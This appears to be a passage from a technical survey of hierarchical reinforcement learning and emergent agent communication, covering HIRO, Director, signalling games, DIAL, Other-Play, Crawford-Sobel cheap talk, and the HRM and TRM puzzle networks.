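HIRO's method depends on the state being a short list of meaningful numbers. If the state is a camera image, a manager that sets goals in the raw state has to specify every pixel. A shorter goal is easier to choose, but it may leave out what the manager needs to specify.

In a second paper, Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much reward such an omission can cost. They compare the best possible policy with the best one that a manager can produce through a given goal space. In the simplest case, the manager gives an order at every step. Suppose that for every action in every state, some goal makes the worker do something with nearly the same effect. "Nearly" means that the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε. The loss is then at most:

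2γ*R* ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount and *R* is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a state can give. The goals have to reproduce only the effects of actions. If two sets of joint movements take the robot to the same place, one goal can serve for both.

The guarantee is loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the total reward of any policy lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can be more than 200 better than another. If ε is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 198, almost the maximum possible. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 19.8. A second theorem covers managers that give orders less often. With an order every ten steps, the bound for a given ε is roughly a tenth as large, but the goals then have to reproduce the effects of every possible ten-step behavior. Both theorems assume that the manager and the worker have learned their jobs as well as possible, so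 they bound only the loss caused by the goal space.

The theory was more useful as a guide to learning a goal space. By its standard, a good goal space lets the program predict the result of a behavior from the starting state and the actions. Nachum and colleagues trained such a space in the ant tasks, including versions that replaced the robot's coordinates with a tiny image from above. The program learned a representation that closely matched the robot's position, even though that position was not part of its input. Most other learned goal spaces made no progress with the ant, and only this one came close to the results with true coordinates. When the ant had to push a block through a maze, the learned goals mainly described the block's position, which determined the reward.

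### Director: a code that can become a picture

Director has to find its way through a maze from a first-person camera and the robot's sense of its own body, without coordinates or a view from above. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) bases Director on a world model, a set of neural networks that learns to predict what will happen. It compresses what the agent senses into a vector of 1,024 numbers, predicts how an action will change that vector, and can turn the vector back into an image.

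Choosing 1,024 numbers would be too hard for the manager, so another network, the goal autoencoder, learns to compress these vectors into codes and to expand them again. A code has eight positions with eight options each, which makes about 16.8 million codes. An order takes three steps:

1. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a code.
2. The autoencoder expands the code into a vector of 1,024 numbers, in the world model's terms.
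3. The worker receives that vector and tries to make the agent's own state vector match it.

The worker never receives the code, which protects it from one source of non-stationarity. The meaning of a code can shift while the autoencoder is learning, but the worker's goals are still expressed in the world model's terms. Those terms can also shift, because the world model is still learning too.

Director doesn't need to relabel old goals either. Its manager and worker train on sequences that the world model generates using the current versions of both, so the manager never learns from the behavior of an outdated worker.

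The worker's reward is the cosine of the angle between the goal and state vectors, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter vector's length to the longer one's. It reaches 1 only when the two vectors match in both direction and length. Using the cosine alone would have encouraged the worker to keep the state vector close to zero, where a small movement can point it in any direction.

Director's standard worker receives no reward from the task, unlike the worker in FeUdal Networks. Hafner and colleagues argue that giving FeUdal Networks' worker that reward casts doubt on the value of its manager, and that the system showed no clear benefit over an LSTM. The second criticism is harsh, given FeUdal Networks' results in Montezuma's Revenge and the memory tasks. But Director does test the manager's value more cleanly, because anything its worker achieves must result from the goals the manager sets.

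### Sparse rewards and readable goals

The hardest tests give a reward only at the end of a long task. In four mazes of increasing size, a simulated ant robot receives a reward only while it is at the goal. Director solved all four mazes, while Dreamer, which uses a similar world model without a hierarchy, solved only the smallest. Plan2Explore, a version of Dreamer that seeks out unfamiliar situations, made some progress in that maze, but its movements were so erratic that the ant often flipped over.

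In another set of tasks, the agent has to step on colored pads in the right order and gets no reward until it completes the sequence. Plan2Explore struggled with five pads and failed completely with six, while Director succeeded with both. Each comparison used five training runs.

Director also learned a wide range of ordinary tasks that don't require long plans, but it sometimes performed worse than Dreamer when its worker didn't receive the task's reward. Giving the worker that reward too closed the gap. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a manager's instructions may be too coarse to cover every detail of a task.

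The world model can turn a goal into an image, so people can see what goals the manager sets. In one maze, the first goal showed a purple wall, the next showed the reward object, and the next showed the brown wall behind it, which brought the ant onto the object. In Crafter, a survival game, some goals showed more wood and stone in the inventory display, and others showed a cave or a small island as night fell. In Pong, the goals showed a higher score on the scoreboard, and the worker had to win the points.

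These pictures don't show everything the goal specifies. For a walking robot, the vector probably also specifies speed, which a still image can't show. A picture can also contain details that don't matter. In one task, the worker collected the right balloons even when the walls looked different from those in the goal. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the images to investigate failures, or to step in while the agent is running. To do that reliably, people would need to know which parts of the picture the worker is acting on.

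### Is it the hierarchy or the exploration?

These tasks don't strictly require a hierarchy. If the agent can see everything relevant in the current state, a policy that chooses one action at a time can be as good as any other. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) therefore investigates why HIRO did so much better than flat agents, which have no hierarchy. HIRO might learn more easily because its manager makes fewer, more meaningful decisions. Or it might just explore better, because a robot trying to reach a place covers more ground than one moving its joints at random.

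To separate the two explanations, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO on four ant tasks. It learned from a mix of 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. The shadow agent matched HIRO on three of the tasks and was slightly worse in the maze, as long as it updated its estimates from the rewards of several steps at a time. It should have done badly if HIRO's advantage lay in learning from higher-level decisions. A flat agent with the same kind of update but without HIRO's experience made almost no progress.

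They then removed the hierarchy altogether, using two methods of exploration:

- Explore & Exploit trains one flat agent to earn the task's reward and another to reach randomly chosen places. Control switches between them at intervals.
- Switching Ensemble trains five flat agents to earn the task's reward, and puts one in control at random for several steps at a time.

Each method matched the hierarchical systems on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse on the task where the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on Ant Push.

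Explore & Exploit succeeds without choosing goals for their usefulness, which casts doubt on the need for a manager. But its goals were still positions on the floor, which the researchers supplied because they suited the tasks. The experiment therefore raises more doubt about learning which goal to set than about having a suitable space of goals. It also supports keeping the modules separate. When Nachum and colleagues merged the policies into one network with several outputs, performance fell in both the hierarchical and the flat systems.

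They did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent reuse skills in new tasks, and they note that other designs or environments might give different results. Later results from Director do not settle the question. In the ant maze, Director needed to explore at the level of goals. It failed without the bonus its manager receives for choosing unfamiliar goals, and giving the bonus to the worker as well made things worse because the leg movements became chaotic. But Hafner and colleagues did not compare Director with Explore & Exploit or Switching Ensemble, and they leave a fuller explanation of its success to future work.

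### Learned subgoals since 2025

The 2025 survey by Klissarov and colleagues treats exploration as one of several possible benefits of a hierarchy, along with easier credit assignment and the reuse of skills, which the 2019 experiments left out. The survey also notes that finding a hierarchy takes computation and sometimes extra practice. An agent that learns only one task may never gain enough from the hierarchy to justify this, but one that faces many related tasks might. The survey still lists non-stationarity as a challenge.

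Some researchers are trying to do without the hierarchy, as in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025). Others are extending it to planning with world models. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the agent receives an image of the situation it should reach. A flat planner would look for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to that image in the model's latent space. It can get stuck when the agent first has to move away from the goal. On long tasks, its prediction errors also build up, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. To address these problems, the paper proposes planning with world models that work at several timescales.

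## Signalling games: agents that invent a code

HIRO and Director express the worker's goals in terms supplied by the environment or a world model. Two modules without such terms have to develop their own shared code. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of this problem, the signalling game.

A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an action. Each state has one right action, and both players gain if the receiver takes it. The signals have no meaning at the start.

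Suppose a shepherd has four whistles and may want his flock in any of four places. In a perfect code, each place has its own whistle, and the dog takes the flock to the right place every time. There are 4! = 24 ways to pair the whistles with the places, so there are 24 perfect codes, all equally good.

This causes no trouble while the partners stay together. But suppose two pairs train separately, and each is equally likely to arrive at any of the 24 codes. If the shepherd from one pair then works with the dog from the other, they have a 1 in 24 chance of sharing the whole code and a 9 in 24 chance of not agreeing on any command. On average they agree on one command in four, which is no better than if the dog guessed.

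A pair can also get stuck with an imperfect code. Suppose the shepherd uses one whistle for both the gate and the barn, and two whistles for the river. The dog then has to guess between the gate and the barn, so if all four places are equally common, the flock ends up in the right place three times out of four. Neither partner can improve this alone. If the shepherd starts using one of the river whistles for the barn, the dog will still go to the river. If the dog starts going to the barn at that whistle, it will be wrong whenever the shepherd uses it for the river.

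### Learning a code by trial and reward

Neural networks face the same difficulty. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly. If the receiver gets it wrong, the sender learns to avoid that message. The paper compares two ways of training agents that share a reward.

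Reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, treats a message as another action. Each agent uses Q-learning to train a recurrent network that estimates the value of every action and message. Foerster and colleagues had to turn off experience replay because the stored records went out of date as the other agents learned. HIRO's relabeling later dealt with the same problem by correcting the records.

Differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training. The message is then an ordinary number inside a single network, so the gradient can pass back from the receiver's error to the sender. After training, the agents send only discrete messages, with positive numbers converted to 1 and all others to 0.

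That conversion would disrupt communication if the receiver had learned to rely on the difference between, say, 0.2 and 0.3. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to each message during training and squashes the result into the range between 0 and 1. The noise, which Foerster and colleagues found essential, hides small differences, so the sender learns to use numbers that are far apart.

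A small example shows why the gradient helps. One agent sees a random bit and sends a one-bit message. The other sees its own random bit and chooses between two actions. The two bits together determine which action earns 1 and which earns −1. Until the receiver learns to use the message, its choice is right half the time whatever the sender does, so both messages earn 0 on average and a RIAL sender has nothing to learn from. In DIAL, the gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did in each case, so the corrections from good and bad outcomes don't cancel out.

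DIAL requires both agents to be in the same training program, so two companies that train their agents separately cannot use it.

### The switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, the warden picks one prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on, may turn it on or off, and may announce that every prisoner has been in the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that they can communicate only through the switch.

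The riddle usually has a hundred prisoners. The experiments had three or four, with a limit of six or ten days. A correct announcement earned 1, a false one −1, and no announcement 0. Even with four prisoners, the problem is far too large to search exhaustively, since each prisoner has 4<sup>88572</sup> possible policies.

With three prisoners, both methods found the best policy within 5,000 training episodes and did much better than agents that could not communicate. In DIAL's code, the switch shows whether one or two prisoners have already been in the room. One bit is enough from the third day on, because a third prisoner would have ended the game. A newcomer who finds the switch in the position for two knows that he is the third.

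With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all the agents ran copies of one network, each with its own identifying number as an extra input. RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL with copies. Using copies makes it easier for agents to agree on a code, but copies rarely suit a manager and a worker.

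In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. They could exchange one bit per step, and four bits arrived in time to be useful. RIAL failed to learn the task, while the DIAL agents worked out a binary code for the ten digits.

### Codes that do not combine

A code can work perfectly in training and still fail on a new message. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, show this with two agents, Q-bot and A-bot. A-bot sees an object that has one of four colors, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as a green dotted square. Q-bot can't see the object but has to name two of its attributes, such as its color and style. In each of two rounds, Q-bot sends a symbol and A-bot replies with one. Q-bot then gives its answer. The agents trained on 80% of the 64 possible objects and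 were tested on the rest.

| Symbols available to Q-bot | Symbols available to A-bot | Does A-bot remember the first round? | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, A-bot mostly ignored the questions and identified each object by a pair of symbols, like a catalog number. A filled red triangle was 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. The agents had no agreed pair for an object they had never seen.

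Q-bot had three symbols and A-bot had twelve, enough for one word per attribute and one per value. Instead, Q-bot's first symbol indicated which two attributes it needed. A-bot's two symbols together identified one of the sixteen possible combinations of values, and the second symbol had no meaning without the first.

The agents developed separate words only when A-bot had four symbols and no memory of the first round. A-bot then had to give the same answer to the same question in either round, so Q-bot had to ask about one attribute at a time. For example, A-bot's symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to the question about color. The test used only about 13 objects, a fifth of the 64, but the scores fit the codes that the agents used.

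A manager needs this kind of code to give new orders. If sheep, goats, gate and barn each have a separate signal, a worker that has taken sheep to the gate and goats to the barn may understand an order to take the goats to the gate.

### Messages without effect

Q-bot could not have answered without A-bot's messages, but when agents can also act on the world, their messages may look meaningful and still have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change what another agent does.

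Researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. Both agents see the payoffs, exchange messages and then act at the same time. The program draws new payoffs at random each round, so the agents' interests coincide only in part.

One common measure of signaling, speaker consistency, compares an agent's messages with its own next actions:

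*SC* = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *m*) is how often action *a* occurs with message *m*, *p*(*a*) and *p*(*m*) are how often each occurs, and the sum covers every pair. The result is 0 if the messages are unrelated to the actions. If an agent takes two actions equally often and its messages always reveal which one it will take, the result is about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

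In the games with two actions, the agents scored 0.202, clearly more than agents that sent random messages. Lowe and colleagues then trained other agents in the same way, except that the program replaced every message with a random one before delivery. These agents scored 0.198, even though the messages they sent could not influence anyone.

The correlation arose because the same network layers fed both the action output and the message output. Those layers learned to separate situations that called for different actions, and the messages reflected that separation. When the agents had separate networks for messages and actions, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs.

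Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend measuring causal influence as well, by changing a message and checking whether the receiver's action changes. In 89% of the games with two actions, and 99.9% of those with eight, changing the message made almost no difference. The main measures have different weaknesses:

| Measure | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | An agent's messages and its own next actions | Leaves out the receiver |
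| Instantaneous coordination | An agent's messages and the other agent's next actions, averaged over many games | Can miss responses that depend on the situation |
| Gain in reward | Results with and without a channel | Says little about which of two systems communicates better |
| Causal influence | The receiver's actions under different messages | Takes a lot of computation if effects are delayed |

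Switching off the channel after training is a less reliable test than it seems, since a network may perform badly only because the missing messages make its input unfamiliar.

Even positive listening is "a relatively weak demand", according to *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021). A dog that runs away at every whistle meets it. To test an order, an experimenter has to change it and check that the result changes as the manager intended. Watching the system isn't enough, because a manager and a worker that both see the goal may appear to be cooperating even if the worker ignores every order.

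### Codes that fail with strangers

The mismatch between separately trained partners can be severe. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and use turns to give hints about color or number. Agents trained with SAD, a leading method, averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their usual partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted at a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but its new partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

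Other-Play discourages such conventions by shuffling labels during training. Swapping the colors in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, so the program can give each agent its own shuffled version, in which one agent's blue may be the other's red. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all the shufflings φ:

maximize E<sub>φ</sub> *J*(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>))

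Here *J* is the expected total reward, and π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are the two agents' parts of the policy. A convention that depends on a specific color fails under most shufflings, so the agents learn to avoid such conventions.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, so when they are paired with strangers who did the same, they match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that both can single out, and earn 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

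In Hanabi, Other-Play raised SAD's average score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. It also raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07 for a stronger version of SAD that learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. These results with people are encouraging but preliminary, since each person played only one game with each agent.

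Some private conventions survive the shuffling. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any color to tell its partner to play the fifth card. If the whistles in Lewis's game are interchangeable, and so are the places, Other-Play can't produce a code, because a whistle carries no information once the program has shuffled it separately for the shepherd and the dog. But in Hanabi, the rules guarantee that a hint about blue points out the blue cards, so the hints have some grounding before training begins.

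Other-Play also needs a list of the labels it may swap. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, do without this list by training a series of agents, each of which learns the best response to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar approach without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

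In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead learn the swaps from experience. They look for label swaps that turn successful policies into equally successful ones, even if the swap would alter the rules of the game. In their Hanabi experiments, ordinary agents averaged a score of 4.02 with unfamiliar partners. Other-Play with all 120 color arrangements raised this to 8.61, and Other-Play with 11 learned swaps raised it to 21.64.

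The method can make agents play much worse with familiar partners. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, learned swaps raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the score with familiar partners from about 162 to 28. The method also fails in a game with two levers and two rounds. With three levers, agents that choose differently in the first round can both move to the lever that neither has tried. With only two, no untried lever is left, and the agents can't tell which of them should switch.

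Agents built on language models avoid part of this problem, since they have all learned human languages and can negotiate a protocol in plain words.

### Orders that set the worker's reward

A designer can also fix what each message means and let the agents learn how to use it. In Ahilan and Dayan's Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies (2019), the manager's message determines the worker's reward.

In the first task, a speaker sees which of several colored landmarks is the target but can't move. A listener can move and sees the landmarks, but doesn't know which is the target. Normally, both would receive a reward based on the listener's distance from the target, and they would have to invent a code. With 12 landmarks and 12 messages, there are 12!, or about 479 million, perfect codes.

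Ahilan and Dayan make the speaker the manager and the listener the worker. Each message stands for one landmark, and the worker's reward depends on its distance from that landmark, even if that landmark is not the true target. Only the manager's reward depends on the true target. The 1993 maze learner used the same method, called reward hiding. It grounds the messages, because the worker can learn that message 3 means landmark 3 while the manager is still choosing messages at random.

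At first, only the worker trains, while the untrained manager sends it messages. The manager must also repeat each message for eight steps, so the worker has time to make progress before the message changes.

Ahilan and Dayan compared their system with DDPG, in which each agent learns separately, and MADDPG, in which each agent's training also draws on what all the others see and do. The table gives the average reward per listener, where numbers closer to zero are better. The last column is for listeners that go to the middle of the landmarks.

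| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal system | MADDPG | DDPG | Going to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With three landmarks, the feudal system had no advantage over MADDPG, but it gained one as the number of landmarks or listeners grew. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the feudal agents started with a dictionary and the others had to invent one. When messages were not repeated, the feudal system did about as well as MADDPG. Repeating messages did not help MADDPG.

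In a harder task, three workers had to cover three targets among six landmarks without colliding. The feudal system covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, with less than a quarter of the collisions. When one worker was faster than the others, the manager always sent it to a distant target and gave the nearby ones to the slower workers. But the designers had chosen the manager and defined the messages. Ahilan and Dayan write that it would be important to study how agents could construct and agree on a language for goals.

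### When the worker wants something else

Only the workers in that task received penalties for collisions, so their interests differed slightly from the manager's, but the manager's messages still set most of their reward. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* how a difference in interests limits what the two can communicate when a message only gives information and the worker has its own idea of a good result.

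Suppose a manager sees how dirty a floor is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A cleaning robot can't see the dirt and has to choose how hard to scrub, also from 0 to 1. The robot's battery use counts against it, so its preferred effort equals the dirt level *x*. The manager prefers slightly more effort, *x* + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Each one's loss is the squared difference between the robot's actual effort and the effort it prefers, and sending messages doesn't add to either loss.

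Exact reports would not last. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the robot believes every report. When the dirt level is 0.5, the manager can report 0.6 and get the effort it wants. If the robot learns to subtract 0.1, the manager has to exaggerate more.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in a stable code, the manager reports only which range the level falls in. Take two messages, "low" and "high", with the boundary at *c*. The robot's best response to each is the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". At the boundary, the manager must be equally satisfied with both responses, or it would gain by sending the wrong message at levels close to *c*. Its preferred effort there must therefore be halfway between them:

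*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

This gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*. For a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3. The robot responds with 0.15 or 0.65, and at the boundary the manager prefers an effort of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary reaches 0 and the "low" range disappears, so no informative message remains.

With more messages, the same condition holds at every boundary and makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the shortest range has length *L*, then *N* ranges fill the scale when

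*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *L* must be greater than 0, a code with *N* messages is possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For a bias of 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the code can have at most two messages. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven.

Wide ranges keep the manager honest because even the smallest lie changes the effort a lot. At a dirt level of 0.2, the manager wants an effort of 0.3. Telling the truth gets it 0.15 and lying gets it 0.65, which is further from 0.3. If the boundary were at 0.5, the two efforts would be 0.25 and 0.75. At a dirt level of 0.45, the manager wants 0.55, and claiming that the level was high would get it closer to that.

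Using two messages, with the boundary at 0.3, still reduces the robot's average loss to about 0.031, from 0.083 when it gets no messages and always scrubs at 0.5. But the agents may not find this code. If the robot ignores the messages, the manager has no reason to choose them carefully, and if the manager sends them at random, the robot is right to ignore them.

Kottur and colleagues compare A-bot's grouping of attributes with these ranges. But their agents shared a reward, so a conflict of interest can't have caused the grouping.

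The limit depends on messages carrying no penalty. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds a second kind of message, in which misreporting is penalised, and finds that the results approach those of the original model as the penalty becomes small. A substantial penalty can support a more detailed code. The designer of the cleaning system could also bring the two goals closer together. If a smaller penalty for battery use cut the bias from 0.1 to 0.05, the manager and the robot could use a third message.

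## Slow and fast modules inside one network

Two modules in one network that learn from the same errors share an objective, but they can update their states at different rates. The slower module can then set the conditions under which the faster one works, much as a manager does for a worker. Nobody has to specify what the slow module's state means, so only experiments can show whether it serves as an instruction to the fast one.

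### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network, HRM, that solves puzzles on a grid. It has a slow module and a fast module of identical design, each with a state made of latent vectors. The fast module updates its state *z*<sub>L</sub> using its current value, the slow module's state *z*<sub>H</sub>, and the puzzle *x*.

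*z*<sub>L</sub> ← *f*<sub>L</sub>(*z*<sub>L</sub>, *z*<sub>H</sub>, *x*)

After a fixed number of these steps, the slow module updates once:

*z*<sub>H</sub> ← *f*<sub>H</sub>(*z*<sub>H</sub>, *z*<sub>L</sub>)

The experiments used two cycles of two fast steps, so one pass has six updates: fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. A final layer then converts *z*<sub>H</sub> into a completed grid. The network can repeat the pass up to 16 times, each time starting from the states the previous pass reached. During training, the program corrects the network after every pass.

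Ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle early, after which further steps change almost nothing. The two speeds in HRM are meant to solve this problem. The fast module settles while the slow state stays fixed, and when the slow state changes, the fast module starts settling toward a new state.

Unlike the worker in the 1993 maze, the fast module gets no reward for obeying. Training also hardly shapes the message that the slow module sends down. To save memory, the program sends the gradient back only through each module's last update and treats all earlier states as constants, including the slow state that the fast module receives. The slow module therefore gets no gradient for how its state affected the fast module's work, and learns only to turn the fast module's result into a better answer.

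HRM's results were striking in June 2025 for a network with 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths) and no training on text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from two or three pairs of example grids, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. HRM also solved 55% of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 of them, and nearly all after training on 3.8 million.

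Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that the modules had taken on different roles. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a module's states vary in. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is 10. Before training, the ratio was about 41 for the slow module and 42 for the fast one. After training on Sudoku, it was about 90 and 30. Training had made the modules different, but they concede that this evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the difference is needed to solve the puzzles.

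### Taking the hierarchy out

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested this directly. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms that HRM works, with a score of 32% on puzzles that are not public. The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, that had the same number of parameters. They left the rest of the training program unchanged and did not tune the replacement. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, and with only one pass the two were level. HRM also does more computation, which may account for part of the gap.

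Repeating the pass mattered far more. Allowing a second pass in training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training, since a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on its first pass than one trained with a single pass.

HRM also depends on training for each task. It receives the test grid with an identifying number for the puzzle, rather than with the example grids, and learns a vector for each number during training. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 tasks in the test, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%. Most of its success therefore came from learning the rules of those particular tasks, rather than from the general planning that the slow module was supposed to provide.

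Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in which one small network makes both the slow and the fast updates. The network needs no separate signal for which update to make, because only the fast update takes the puzzle as input. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. It also scored 85.3% on a set of large mazes where HRM had scored 74.5%. These were good scores for tiny networks, but not records; the same paper lists xAI's Grok 4, a very large language model, at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1.

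Its most informative tests changed one feature of TRM at a time. These are the results on Sudoku, with 1,000 training puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One network, two states | 87.4% |
| Two networks, two states | 82.4% |
| One network, seven states | 77.6% |
| One network, one state | 71.9% |
| One network, two states, gradient through the last two updates only | 56.5% |

Merging the networks improved performance, but merging the states reduced it. Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation is that the slow state is the current answer, while the fast state holds the intermediate reasoning. The final layer can turn the slow state, but not the fast one, into a filled-in Sudoku grid. A network with one state has to store both the answer and the reasoning in it. On this reading, HRM's slow module passes down a draft answer for the fast module to improve. This fits HRM's training, in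 which the slow module learns only from the quality of the answer.

In the last row of the table, TRM with HRM's shortened gradient did little better than HRM's 55%. How far back the gradient went made more difference than the number of networks, so the hierarchy should not get too much credit or blame for the results.

The case against two networks is also weaker than it looks, because the two-network version has twice as many parameters and may have scored lower for that reason alone. Large networks memorize the puzzles when there are so few to train on, and adding layers to TRM lowered its score too. TRM's ARC-AGI-1 score also depends on how it is tested. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solves nothing if its puzzle number is blank or wrong, and that taking a vote over 1,000 attempts adds 10.75 points.

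These puzzles do not require two networks, but having two states that change at different speeds helps. Neither set of tests provides much evidence about managers that set subgoals, because the program compares every pass with the complete right answer, so the network never has to assign credit for a late reward.

### Finding orders that a model already follows

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) began with a model that had learned to predict the next action in recordings of agents. The agents visited colored places in a certain order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. The model had never been given instructions, and the recordings did not include the agents' goals.

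Guessing where an agent is going makes its next step easier to predict, and the model had apparently learned to make a similar guess. On the grid, a simple classifier could read the agent's current destination from the model's activations, and the classifier's confidence increased as the agent moved.

The researchers then tested whether changing the activations could work as an order. For each destination they trained a matrix *U*, which changes an activation vector *e* partway through the network:

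*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

Switching these matrices on in the right sequence let the model complete longer journeys than it had seen in training, with the destinations in new orders, and required no retraining. The method worked best near the middle of the network, probably because enough layers remained after that point to turn a destination into individual movements.

At this stage people were still supplying the destinations and choosing when to switch. The next system, the metacontroller, had to discover both from unlabeled recordings. It has three parts:

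1. An encoder looks at the model's activations over a whole recording, including the part still to come, and proposes a code *z̃*(*t*) at each step.
2. A gate β(*t*), between 0 and 1, decides how much of the proposal to accept: *z*(*t*) = β(*t*) *z̃*(*t*) + (1 − β(*t*)) *z*(*t* − 1).
3. A decoder turns the resulting code into a matrix *U*, which changes the model's activations.

If the current code is 2 and the encoder's candidate is 10, a gate of 0 keeps the code at 2, a gate of 0.25 moves it to 4, and a gate of 1 changes it to 10.

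Training rewards the metacontroller for making the recorded actions more probable, but the lower model is frozen. A code can therefore help only if it changes the activations in a way that the lower model already converts into those actions.

Training also penalizes the amount of information in the codes, because an encoder that sees the future could otherwise pass down every movement in turn instead of finding broad orders. With a suitable penalty, the gate stayed almost closed for most of the journey and opened when the agent turned towards a new place. Nobody had labelled those moments, and training did not explicitly require the gate to open rarely. The codes also kept their meanings in new layouts, so one might mean "go to blue" wherever blue was.

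Freezing the model was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it together with the metacontroller, the gate usually opened only once, at the start. A single code then had to cover the whole journey, so a manager could not combine the parts in a different order. Freezing the worker had hurt HIRO in difficult navigation tasks, but here the lower model had already learned the necessary movements from the recordings.

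### Learning from one reward at the end

The final experiment used longer sequences of destinations and gave a single reward if the agent completed the whole sequence correctly. An agent that chose actions from the lower model at random succeeded about once in a million attempts. GRPO, a standard method for training language models by reward, failed because it had almost no successes to learn from.

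The alternative was to learn at the level of orders. A policy that used only past information replaced the encoder, which had also used future information. The new policy chose the codes and learned from the reward, while everything below it stayed frozen. The gate could now only be fully open or fully closed, so each order stayed in force until the next.

A simplified case shows the gain. If a task requires visiting three destinations in the right order, and there are eight to choose from each time, choosing at random succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, no matter how many steps it takes to reach each one.

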